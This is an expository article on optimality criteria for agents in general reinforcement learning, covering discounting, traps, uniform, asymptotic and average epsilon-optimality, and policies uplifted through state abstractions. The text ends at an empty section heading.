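# Optimality Criteria for Agents in General Reinforcement Learning Environments

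## What is a general environment, and what is lost without ergodicity?

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from reward. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect high reward over time. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees everything that matters, that the number of possible situations is finite, and that any situation can recur. General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions. Its environments may depend on the whole past, may hide most of what is going on, and may allow mistakes that the agent can never undo. An optimality criterion defines precisely what it means for such an agent to act well. There are several criteria, and a policy that satisfies one can fail another badly.

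Much of the standard formulation comes from Marcus Hutter and his doctoral students at the Australian National University. Two of the students' theses, Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and Majeed's *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), set up the problem in nearly the same way.

### The interaction loop

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, in Leike's example, the actions are motor commands and data packets, the observations are camera and sensor readings, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history $h$ is everything so far:

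$$h = a_1 o_1 r_1\; a_2 o_2 r_2 \;\ldots\; a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each history, the probabilities $\pi(a \mid h)$ of the next action. An environment $\mu$ is the matching rule for the other side: for each history and action, it gives the probabilities $\mu(o, r \mid h, a)$ of the next observation and reward. Neither rule has any limit on how far back it may reach. (Majeed lets the environment move first, so that a history there begins and ends with an observation. Nothing of substance turns on the order.)

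Both theses assume that the sets of actions and observations are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This loses little generality, since rescaling any bounded reward into that range doesn't change the ranking of policies. A stronger assumption is that the agent and environment are separate and interact only through the loop. This is accurate for a program playing chess, but Leike concedes that it is often false for a machine in the real world, whose hardware is part of the environment it acts on.

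### Value and the effective horizon

An agent that never stops can collect an infinite sum of rewards, and comparing infinite sums is no use. The usual remedy is to discount: a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as a reward now, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, from a history $h$ on, is then

$$V^\pi_\mu(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\big[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots \,\big|\, h\,\big]$$

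The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps values between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1 for ever is worth exactly 1. (Without it, as in Majeed's thesis, values at $\gamma = 0.9$ run up to 10.) The optimal value $V^*_\mu(h)$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from $h$, and a policy's value gap at $h$ is $V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h)$. The action value $Q^*_\mu(h,a)$ is what the agent gets by taking action $a$ at $h$ and acting optimally ever after. Two equations tie these together:

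$$Q^*_\mu(h,a) = \sum_{o,r} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,V^*_\mu(h\,a\,o\,r)\big], \qquad V^*_\mu(h) = \max_a Q^*_\mu(h,a)$$

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward weighted by $1-\gamma$, plus the optimal value of the resulting history weighted by $\gamma$. Under the finiteness assumptions above, some deterministic policy attains the optimal value at every history at once.

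These equations have the same form as textbook Bellman equations, except that the history on the right is always longer than the one on the left, by one action, one observation and one reward. No history ever occurs twice, so the equations never lead back to a value that has already appeared. Majeed calls them a "pseudo-recursion" for this reason. A textbook problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 action values and 400 equations to determine them. Over histories, the number of unknowns is infinite and grows quickly with length. With just two actions and two possible responses, there are $4^{20}$ histories of twenty steps, which is more than a trillion. An agent also never sees the same history again, so it can use what it learns about an action at one history only by treating some other histories as alike.

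Discounting does at least cut the future down to size. After $k$ steps the remaining rewards carry a total weight of $\gamma^k$, and the effective horizon for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the first $k$ at which this weight is no more than $\varepsilon$, that is, $\lceil \log_\gamma \varepsilon \rceil$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$,

$$\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9} = \frac{-4.605}{-0.1054} \approx 43.7$$

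which rounds up to 44 steps. Two policies that choose alike for the next 44 steps can therefore differ in value by at most 0.01, whatever they do afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the figure is 459.

With a fixed $\gamma$, the horizon stays the same length over time. Other ways of discounting can make it grow. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $1/t^2$, for instance, the horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 is about $99t$, so the agent looks further ahead as time passes. This affects whether a mistake counts as repairable, because an agent with a long horizon loses little value by taking a long detour back to safety.

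### What the general case gives up

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the latest observation (the "state") and the current action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. Most games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console that became a standard test for learning programs, are MDPs if the program treats the last four screen frames as a single observation. The console has 128 bytes of memory, so such a game has at most $256^{128}$ states. This number is huge but finite, and a game can return to a state it was in before.

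General environments need not have any such summary of the past. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's 2000 paper setting out the framework, gives an example. The agent can output 0 or 1, and it receives a reward only when it outputs 1 and, for some number $l$, it produced an unbroken run of roughly $\sqrt{l}$ zeros that ended $l$ steps ago. Outputting 0 for 10 steps thus makes about 100 steps of reward available, and doing so for 100 steps makes about 10,000 available. No finite set of states can describe this environment, because the number of rewarded steps still available has no upper limit.

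Partial observation is a more ordinary reason why the latest observation is not enough. A shopper in a supermarket cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it. Researchers model such cases as partially observable MDPs, in which a hidden state evolves and the agent sees only signals that depend on it. If infinitely many hidden states are allowed, every environment can be modelled this way, with the history itself as the state.

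Leike calls an MDP *ergodic* if, under every policy, the expected number of steps from any state to any other is finite. It is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy makes that number finite. (Leike's term is "weakly communicating", which other authors use for a slightly looser condition.) A house with two rooms, in which the agent can stay or switch, is communicating but not ergodic, because an agent that always stays never reaches the other room. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of having the other action's effect, the house becomes ergodic, because no policy can keep the agent out of either room forever.

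Ergodicity lets an agent recover from its mistakes. In an ergodic MDP, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so it can retry every action, average the results and correct itself. A mistake sets it back only by the time it takes to return. The same holds in a communicating MDP if the agent chooses actions that lead back. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that there is a single policy whose average value converges to the optimum in every ergodic MDP, even though the agent isn't told which one it is in. The same paper notes that no such policy exists for some classes of environments.

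Even if an agent can recover from a mistake, it may lose a lot of reward first. Suppose a mistake leaves the agent without reward for 44 steps, after which it earns 1 per step forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its value just after the mistake is $0.9^{44}$, or just under 0.01, so by this measure the mistake is almost as bad as a permanent one.

General environments lack ergodicity for two reasons, and only the second is harmful. The first is that no history repeats. A chess player who loses and sets up the board again has a new history but the same prospects. The second is traps, which are situations with low reward that no later action can escape. Leike contrasts these with Atari, where losing a game only returns the player to the start, so careless exploration does little harm. A robot that drives off a cliff has no later attempt in which to apply the lesson. An agent therefore has to avoid some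 mistakes without ever having made them, whereas the learning algorithms of Leike's day learned which states were bad by visiting them.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that algorithms designed to learn in broad classes of environments eventually fall into every trap they encounter, because at some point they explore at random. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing the agent's life into episodes. Both assumptions give the agent further chances after a mistake, which the actual environment may not do.

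How much a trap matters also depends on the discount. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot with two routes. The direct route takes 10 time steps but leads through a crowd, where the robot has a 1 per cent chance on each trip of meeting someone who destroys it. The safe route takes 20. If we scale the rewards so that a delivery earns 1 and each time step subtracts 0.01, the direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 0.89 against 0.80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average and earns about 89 over its lifetime, while a robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. If the reward arrives at the end of each trip, the direct route still has the higher discounted value for every $\gamma$ below about 0.9992, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$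 maximizes its discounted value by risking the crowd every time.

Baumann and colleagues are mainly concerned with another sense of "ergodic", in which a reward process is ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. Their chief example is a gambler who stakes everything on a fair coin every round and gains 50 per cent or loses 40. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but the most likely outcome shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, and nearly everyone ends up with close to nothing. The two senses are related, since in a finite MDP that is ergodic in the first sense the averages agree in the long run, barring strict cycles. But the averages also agree whenever every reward is equal, even in an environment whose states the agent can never revisit. In the literature on general environments, "ergodicity" nearly always has the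 first sense, that the agent can find a way back.

### Heaven and hell

The smallest example of what goes wrong has two environments, in which only the agent's first action affects its reward. It appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and Leike gives this version. In environment $\mu_1$, taking action $\alpha$ first leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, and taking $\beta$ first leads to heaven, where it is always 1. In $\mu_2$ the two actions are swapped.

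The optimal value at the start is 1 in both environments. An agent that does not know which one it is in has the empty history to go on, and the empty history is the same in both. A policy that takes $\alpha$ with probability $p$ has value $1-p$ in $\mu_1$ and $p$ in $\mu_2$:

| First action | Value in $\mu_1$ | Value in $\mu_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\beta$ | 1 | 0 |
| fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

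The two values add up to 1, so every policy has a value gap of at least 1/2 in one of the environments, and each deterministic choice has a gap of 1 in one of them. The coin flip gives the best guarantee, but its value of 1/2 is an average over many runs. In each run, the agent ends up in heaven or hell and stays there, so the run is worth either 1 or 0.

The difficulty in this example comes entirely from an irreversible choice that the agent has to make before it has any evidence. Both environments are tiny, deterministic MDPs, and the agent can see its state, so long memory, noise and hidden states play no part.

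The trouble goes away if the agent has a third action that leads from heaven or hell back to the start, with a reward of 0 for that step. The agent can then try $\alpha$, and if the reward is 0 it can go back and take $\beta$. This policy has value 1 in $\mu_2$. In $\mu_1$ it loses two steps of reward and has value $\gamma^2$, which approaches 1 as $\gamma$ does. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the third action therefore raises the best guaranteed value from 0.5 to at least $\gamma^2 = 0.81$. Once the agent has found heaven, its value gap stays zero.

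### Known and unknown environments

If the agent is told that it is in $\mu_1$, it should take $\beta$. Discussions of optimality often blur the distinction between this case and one where the environment is unknown. In a known environment $\mu$, we can judge a policy $\pi$ by comparing $V^\pi_\mu$ with $V^*_\mu$. Both have definite values at each history, even if nobody has the computing power to find them. Leike calls the search for the best policy in a known environment planning. This problem is conceptually clear, and the planner can treat a trap like any other fact about the environment.

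One can also ask how good a policy is when the environment is known only to belong to some class, such as the pair above, all ergodic MDPs, or every environment that a computer could simulate. Leike states this learning problem in general form as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of the class, and calls the wording deliberately vague because it leaves open how to trade more reward in one environment against less in another. The optimal policy for $\mu$ doesn't solve this problem, because finding it requires knowing the true environment in advance. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lists this objection in a table of proposed notions of optimality and their problems.

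An agent that doesn't know its environment can lose value even where there are no traps. Suppose there are 45 actions, of which one gives reward 1 every time and the others give 0. An agent that knows the right action has value 1. An agent that doesn't can only try the actions one after another, and for any fixed order there is an environment in which the right one comes last. There the agent gets no reward for 44 steps and acts optimally from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value at the start is again just under 0.01. (A random order does better, at about 0.22 in each of the 45 environments.) Evaluating the agent only at the first step and only at the hundredth therefore gives opposite verdicts, both based on correct measurements.

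In a known environment, a policy has one value at each history, and near-optimality depends on how small the value gap is and at which histories. Over a class of environments, a policy has a list of values, one for each environment. In the heaven and hell example, the lists are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), and each is worse than each of the others in one environment.

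## When does a policy count as ε-optimal?

Papers differ on the histories at which an ε-optimal policy's value must be close to optimal. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) requires this at every history, while *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) requires it only at the empty history, that is, at the start. A policy that meets the second definition can still lose nearly all the achievable value later on.

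### Three sets of policies

Majeed distinguishes three sets of policies for a fixed environment $\mu$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $g(h)$ be the value gap of a policy $\pi$ at history $h$, and let $h_t$ be the history just before the action at step $t$, so $h_1$ is empty.

A policy is uniformly ε-optimal if its gap is at most ε at every history:

$$\pi \in \Pi^{\sup}_\varepsilon \iff \sup_h\, g(h) \le \varepsilon$$

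The supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all histories, including those the policy would never produce. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the policy is exactly optimal, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines an optimal policy this way. Leike uses "less than ε" instead of "at most ε", which matters only when some gap equals ε exactly.

Majeed considers the uniform condition too strict for an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment, because such an agent may have to give up some reward to find out where it is. A policy is asymptotically ε-optimal if its gap comes down to ε in the long run:

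$$\pi \in \Pi^{\infty}_\varepsilon \iff \limsup_{t \to \infty}\, g(h_t) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

The upper limit (lim sup) is the lowest level that the gap eventually exceeds by no more than any given positive margin, however small. It is used instead of an ordinary limit because the gap may go up and down forever without settling. The probability is over the histories that $\pi$ itself produces in $\mu$. "With probability 1" allows exceptions that never happen in practice, such as a fair coin landing heads on every toss forever.

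Finally, a policy is ε-optimal on average if the running average of its gaps comes down to ε:

$$\pi \in \overline{\Pi}^{\infty}_\varepsilon \iff \limsup_{n \to \infty}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g(h_t) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Majeed calls these policies "pseudo-regret" ε-optimal. (At $\gamma = 0.9$, an ε of 0.1 on the thesis's unscaled values is an ε of 0.01 here.)

Earlier versions of both long-run conditions appear in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). There, a policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its gap tends to zero in each of them, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average gap does. These are the asymptotic and average conditions with $\varepsilon = 0$, imposed on every environment in the class. Determining whether any agent can satisfy them is much harder than determining whether a given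 policy does so in one known environment.

### Each set contains the one before

Majeed states that

$$\Pi^{\sup}_\varepsilon \subseteq \Pi^{\infty}_\varepsilon \subseteq \overline{\Pi}^{\infty}_\varepsilon$$

and that this follows trivially from the definitions. The step from uniform to asymptotic really is trivial. If the gap is at most ε at every history, it is at most ε at every step of whatever history the policy produces, and so is its upper limit.

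The step from asymptotic to average takes a little more. Take any infinite history along which the upper limit of the gap is at most ε, and pick a small margin $\eta > 0$. After some step $N$, the gap never exceeds $\varepsilon + \eta$. Up to step $N$ it may be anything, but no gap is larger than 1. For $n > N$, therefore,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{N}{n} + \varepsilon + \eta$$

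As $n$ grows, $N/n$ goes to zero. For example, a thousand steps with the worst possible gap contribute at most 0.01 to the average after 100,000 steps. The upper limit of the average is therefore at most $\varepsilon + \eta$, and since the margin $\eta$ was arbitrary, it is at most $\varepsilon$. This argument holds for every history that satisfies the asymptotic condition, and the set of such histories has probability 1.

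### Why the sets differ

One very simple environment is enough to separate all three. A two-armed bandit is named after the slot machine: the agent has two actions, called arms, and here one of them always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. Nothing the agent does affects what the arms pay later, so the optimal value is 1 at every history. If a policy pulls the bad arm at certain fixed steps, its gap at step $t$ is the discounted weight of the bad pulls still to come:

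$$g(h_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{\text{bad pulls at } s \,\ge\, t} \gamma^{\,s-t}$$

Suppose a policy pulls the bad arm for the first ten steps and the good arm after that. Its gap at the start is $1 - \gamma^{10}$, or about 0.65 at $\gamma = 0.9$. From step 11 on, the gap is zero. This policy is asymptotically 0-optimal, but it isn't uniformly ε-optimal for any ε below 0.65.

A policy can also fail the uniform condition without ever making a mistake. Suppose a policy pulls the good arm as long as the history contains no bad pull, and otherwise pulls the bad arm forever. An agent that follows this policy from the start never pulls the bad arm, so the policy's gap is zero at every step. At a history that contains one bad pull, its gap is 1. The asymptotic condition does not cover such a history, because the policy produces it with probability zero. The history could still occur if a motor slipped,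 or if someone else controlled the agent for the first few steps.

A policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on separates the asymptotic set from the average one. At each of these steps the gap is at least $1-\gamma$, because the immediate reward lost has that weight. There are infinitely many such steps, so the policy is not asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below $1-\gamma$.

Its average gap nevertheless tends to zero. A bad pull at step $s$ adds $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{s-t}$ to the gap at each step $t$ up to $s$, and summed over all those steps this comes to less than 1. By step $n$ there have been at most $\log_2 n + 1$ bad pulls. Bad pulls after step $n$ also add something to the gaps before it, but in total no more than $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. So

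$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\left(\log_2 n + 1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) \;\to\; 0$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the average gap falls from about 0.007 after a thousand steps to about 0.00002 after a million, but the gap itself still jumps to 0.1 at every power of two.

The lapses can even get worse over time. Suppose the policy pulls the bad arm once from step 2, twice from step 4, three times from step 8, and in general $k$ times in a row from step $2^k$. Its gap at the start of a lapse is then at least $1-\gamma^k$, which approaches 1, the largest possible gap. Yet it makes only 190 bad pulls in the first million steps, and its average gap still tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that a policy satisfying their weak condition can make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided they take up a vanishing fraction of the time. They allow this so that an agent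 can keep exploring forever, but less and less often.

If a policy makes mistakes at regular intervals, neither its gap nor its average gap goes to zero. A policy that pulls the bad arm at every tenth step has a long-run average gap of 0.1 for any discount factor $\gamma$, because each bad pull adds nearly 1 to the running total of the gaps. The gap at each bad pull is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^{10})$, which is about 0.15 when $\gamma = 0.9$. With that discount factor and $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the policy is ε-optimal on average but not asymptotically.

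### Counting the large gaps

Majeed gives a second formula for the asymptotic set and calls it equivalent to the definition. It requires that the number of steps with a gap above ε be finite, with probability 1:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{1}\big(g(h_t) > \varepsilon\big) < \infty$$

Requiring that only finitely many gaps exceed ε is stricter than the definition, which requires the gap's upper limit to be at most ε. If only finitely many gaps exceed ε, the gap eventually stays at or below ε, so its upper limit is at most ε. The converse fails because a gap of $\varepsilon + 1/n$ at step $n$ has upper limit ε but exceeds ε at every step.

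One such policy in the same bandit pulls the bad arm at step $n$ with probability $\varepsilon + 1/n$, capped at 1. Its gap at step $n$ is a weighted average of these probabilities from step $n$ on. For any ε below 1, the probabilities stay above ε and fall towards it, so the gap does too.

The formula becomes correct if the count has to be finite for every tolerance larger than ε, instead of for ε itself. This is just what an upper limit of at most ε means. (It is enough to check the tolerances $\varepsilon + 1/k$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and countably many conditions that each hold with probability 1 also hold jointly with probability 1.)

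The slip is usually harmless. For example, a policy that is asymptotically 0.09-optimal has only finitely many gaps above 0.1. The inclusions between the three sets are also unaffected, because they rely on the definition. The slip matters most at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the faulty formula requires a policy to become exactly optimal after finitely many steps, while the definition only requires its gap to tend to zero.

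Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, call a high-probability upper bound on this count the sample-complexity of a policy. Under a bound for a single ε, the policy can stay ε short of optimal forever. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017), therefore bound the number of errors for all tolerances at once. They study an agent that plays repeated episodes from the same start, and count the episodes in which its policy falls short of optimal by more than ε. They conclude from the joint bound that the agent's policies converge to optimal ones with high probability. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of bounds that hold with high probability up to a small error, describes the joint bound as strictly stronger than a bound for a single tolerance.

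Majeed also says the formula highlights a connection with the number of "wrong" actions. The connection is loose because the value gap at each step also depends on later actions. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an isolated bad pull pushes the gap over the tolerance at the step of the pull and at the six steps before it, even though the agent acts correctly at those six. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an isolated bad pull makes a gap of only 0.01, so the count doesn't include it.

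### From near-best actions to a small gap

The uniform condition is hard to check directly because it concerns the whole future from every history. It is often easier to check how much the agent would lose by taking a given action now and acting optimally afterwards, which is $V^*(h) - Q^*(h,a)$. Hutter (2014) proves in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that if a policy's action loses at most $\delta$ in this sense at every history, the policy's value gap is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ at every history.

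For the proof, take a deterministic policy $\pi$, let $a = \pi(h)$ be its action at $h$, and let $Q^\pi(h,a)$ be the value of taking $a$ and then continuing with $\pi$. This is just $V^\pi(h)$, so the gap splits into two parts:

$$g(h) = \big[V^*(h) - Q^*(h,a)\big] + \big[Q^*(h,a) - Q^\pi(h,a)\big]$$

By assumption the part in the first brackets is at most δ. In the other part, both terms start with the same action, so the immediate reward cancels and only the discounted gap at the next history $h'$ remains:

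$$Q^*(h,a) - Q^\pi(h,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[g(h') \,\big|\, h,a\big] \le \gamma G, \qquad \text{where } G = \sup_h\, g(h)$$

So $g(h) \le \delta + \gamma G$ at every history, and therefore $G \le \delta + \gamma G$. Since $G$ is at most 1 and so certainly finite, we can subtract $\gamma G$ from both sides and divide, which gives

$$G \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound is also a sum of discounted losses. The policy may lose δ at every step, and with discounting these losses total $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \ldots$, which equals the bound. The argument also holds for a policy that chooses at random, if δ limits its expected loss at each history. Hutter's values lack the factor $1-\gamma$, but the lemma holds on either scale because the factor changes δ and the gap in the same proportion.

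No factor smaller than $1/(1-\gamma)$ works in general. In the bandit, one bad pull followed by good ones loses $\delta = 1-\gamma$. Pulling the bad arm forever gives a gap of 1, which equals $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The factor is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At the latter value, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 requires every action to be within 0.0001 of the best.

Conversely, if a deterministic policy $\pi$ is uniformly ε-optimal, then $Q^*(h,\pi(h)) \ge V^\pi(h) \ge V^*(h) - \varepsilon$, so each of its actions is within the same ε of the best.

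The lemma also implies that, with geometric discounting, the uniform set is never empty for $\varepsilon > 0$. If the number of actions is finite, then at each history some action attains the highest action value. A policy that always takes such an action has $\delta = 0$, so its gap is zero everywhere and it is exactly optimal. If there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. In a bandit with arms numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., where arm $k$ pays $1 - 1/k$, the optimal value is 1 and no policy reaches it. But a policy that always pulls arm 100 has a gap of 0.01 at every history. In general, an agent can choose at each history an action within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ of the highest attainable value, and by the lemma its gap is then at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. The asymptotic and average sets, which contain the uniform set, are therefore never empty either.

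Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a best policy exists by a different route, which also covers other ways of discounting. They call two policies close if both take the same actions on all histories up to some late step. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many ways to act up to any given step, so the set of all policies is compact, meaning that any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. Because of discounting, close policies have nearly the same value, so value is a continuous function of the policy. A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, so some policy attains the highest value.

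This maximum is taken from one starting point. For a single policy to be optimal at every history, the relative weights the agent gives to rewards at different time steps must not change as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent may collect one reward at a time of its choosing, and collecting it at step $n$ pays $n/(n+1)$. An agent that always counts just the current step and the next one prefers 2/3 at step 2 to 1/2 at step 1, so it waits. At step 2 it prefers 3/4 at step 3, and because the next step always pays more, it never collects the reward.

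No policy is optimal at every history by this agent's changing standards. A policy that is optimal at one step must collect at the next, but at that next step it would be better to wait. An agent with geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$ plans at the start to collect at step 3, where the discounted reward is $0.9^2 \times 3/4 \approx 0.61$, and collecting is still optimal when it gets there. If the weight of a reward depends only on how far ahead it lies, geometric discounting is the only kind that always gives consistent plans.

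### Closeness at the start only

A policy is ε-optimal at the start if $g(h_1) \le \varepsilon$. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* uses this definition for episodic problems, in which every episode ends with probability 1 and the agent then restarts with an empty history. It's natural to judge a policy by its starting value in these problems, because that value is the expected result of an episode. The starting value is a less natural measure for an agent that is never reset, since it spends nearly all its time at later histories.

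A small gap at the start does put some limit on later gaps. Suppose the policy $\pi$ reaches a history $h$ after $t$ steps with probability $p$. Compare it with a policy that does the same as $\pi$ until it reaches $h$, and from there on acts optimally. The change is worth $g(h)$ at $h$. Seen from the start, it comes $t$ steps later and only with probability $p$, so it raises the starting value by $\gamma^t p\, g(h)$. No policy can improve on $\pi$ by more than $\pi$'s own gap at the start, which is at most ε. Hence

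$$\gamma^t p\, g(h) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad g(h) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^t p}$$

The limit becomes weak quite fast. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $t = 20$, $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$,

$$\frac{0.01}{0.9^{20} \times 0.1} \approx \frac{0.01}{0.1216 \times 0.1} \approx 0.82$$

The table gives the largest gap allowed at other histories, for the same γ and ε. Where the formula exceeds 1, any gap is allowed and the entry is 1.

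| Steps taken | Reached with probability 1 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |

Gaps of this size can occur. Suppose an agent's actions matter only if an alarm sounds after 20 steps, which happens with probability 0.1. The right response to the alarm then brings a reward of 1 per step forever, and the wrong one brings 0.18. A policy with the wrong response has a gap of 0.82 when the alarm sounds, but its gap at the start is just under 0.01. If the alarm's probability were 0.01, even a policy whose response brought no reward would pass the test at the start.

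The same argument limits the expected gap more tightly than the gap at any one unlikely history. Letting the comparison policy switch to optimal behaviour at every history of $t$ steps shows that the expected gap after $t$ steps is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^t$, which is about 0.08 after 20 steps in the alarm example. A small starting gap therefore rules out poor behaviour that is both early and likely.

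With $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives a gap of zero at every history that the policy reaches with positive probability. Leike also observes that a policy with the optimal starting value takes optimal actions at every history it can reach, whereas a policy that is only ε-optimal at the start need not be ε-optimal later. Even an optimal starting value does not constrain what the policy does at histories it cannot reach. Hutter defines an optimal policy by its starting value alone and then describes it as taking a best action at each history. This follows from the definition at histories the policy can reach, but is an extra requirement at the others.

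Uniform ε-optimality implies ε-optimality at the start, since the empty history is one of the histories. The two long-run conditions neither imply ε-optimality at the start nor follow from it. In the bandit with $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy that begins with ten bad pulls is asymptotically 0-optimal but has a starting gap of 0.65. A policy that makes 44 good pulls and then pulls the bad arm forever has a starting gap of $0.9^{44}$, just under 0.01, but its gap is 1 from step 45 on, so its average gap tends to 1.

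## Why must a policy found through an abstraction be near-optimal at every history?

Because no history occurs twice, a common approach is to group histories into a small number of states, solve the simplified problem as if it were an MDP, and use the solution in the original environment. This policy is optimal in the simplified problem but may not be near-optimal in the original environment, where its performance depends on the history at which one evaluates it.

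### From histories to a policy

An abstraction is a map $\psi$ that assigns each history to one of finitely many states. It might keep only the latest observation or the last four frames of a video game. For a household robot that has looked into every kitchen cabinet, *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* suggests the shopping list. If the agent takes action $a$ at history $h$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

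$$\mu_\psi(s' \mid h,a) = \sum_{o,r:\ \psi(h\,a\,o\,r)=s'} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)$$

This probability can still depend on all of $h$. Two histories in the same state may have different futures, so the states need not form an MDP.

To get an MDP anyway, one averages over the histories in each state. The weights for this average are the dispersion distribution $B$, where $B(h \mid s,a)$ is the weight of history $h$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each pair of state and action the weights sum to 1, and histories outside $s$ have weight zero. With $r(h,a)$ as the expected immediate reward, the surrogate MDP is

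$$\bar\mu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_h B(h \mid s,a)\,\mu_\psi(s' \mid h,a), \qquad \bar r(s,a) = \sum_h B(h \mid s,a)\, r(h,a)$$

Its optimal values satisfy

$$\bar q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar\mu(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar v(s'), \qquad \bar v(s) = \max_a \bar q(s,a)$$

There are only finitely many of these equations, and the same unknowns appear on both sides, so a standard algorithm such as value iteration can solve them. The surrogate's optimal policy $\bar\pi$ takes an action with the highest $\bar q$ in each state. The last step is to uplift it to the original environment:

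$$\pi(h) = \bar\pi(\psi(h))$$

At each history, the agent looks up the state and takes the action that is optimal for that state in the surrogate.

If all histories in a state have the same next-state probabilities and expected rewards, the weights make no difference and the uplifted policy is exactly optimal. Otherwise the surrogate depends on $B$, and the policy may too.

### Where the weights come from

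An agent that learns from experience usually doesn't choose $B$. It counts how often each next state followed when it took action $a$ in state $s$, and divides by the number of times it took $a$ there. Hutter shows that under weak conditions these ratios approach the transition probabilities of a surrogate MDP. The weights of that surrogate depend on the behaviour policy, which is the policy the agent follows while gathering data. For a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$,

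$$B(h \mid s,a) = w_t(s,a)\; P(h_t = h \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Here $P$ is the probability under the behaviour policy, and the time weights $w_t(s,a)$ sum to 1 over all steps. Without the weights, the probabilities would sum to 1 at every step, and so to infinity over all steps. In Hutter's construction, $w_t(s,a)$ is proportional to the probability that the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at step $t$.

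The weights depend on the action as well as the state. If the behaviour policy acts differently at two histories mapped to the same state, the action is evidence about which history occurred. Standard work on merging MDP states mostly uses weights that depend on the state alone.

### The test

For Majeed, the key question is whether the uplifted policy belongs to the uniformly ε-optimal set of the true environment, $\pi \in \Pi^{\sup}_\varepsilon(\mu)$. Membership depends only on values in $\mu$. The surrogate's own value $\bar v$ is no evidence of membership, because the surrogate's equations have an exact solution for any map, even one that puts every history into a single state. Hutter concludes that the reduced problem is not enough to judge the quality of the map.

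### A door and a light

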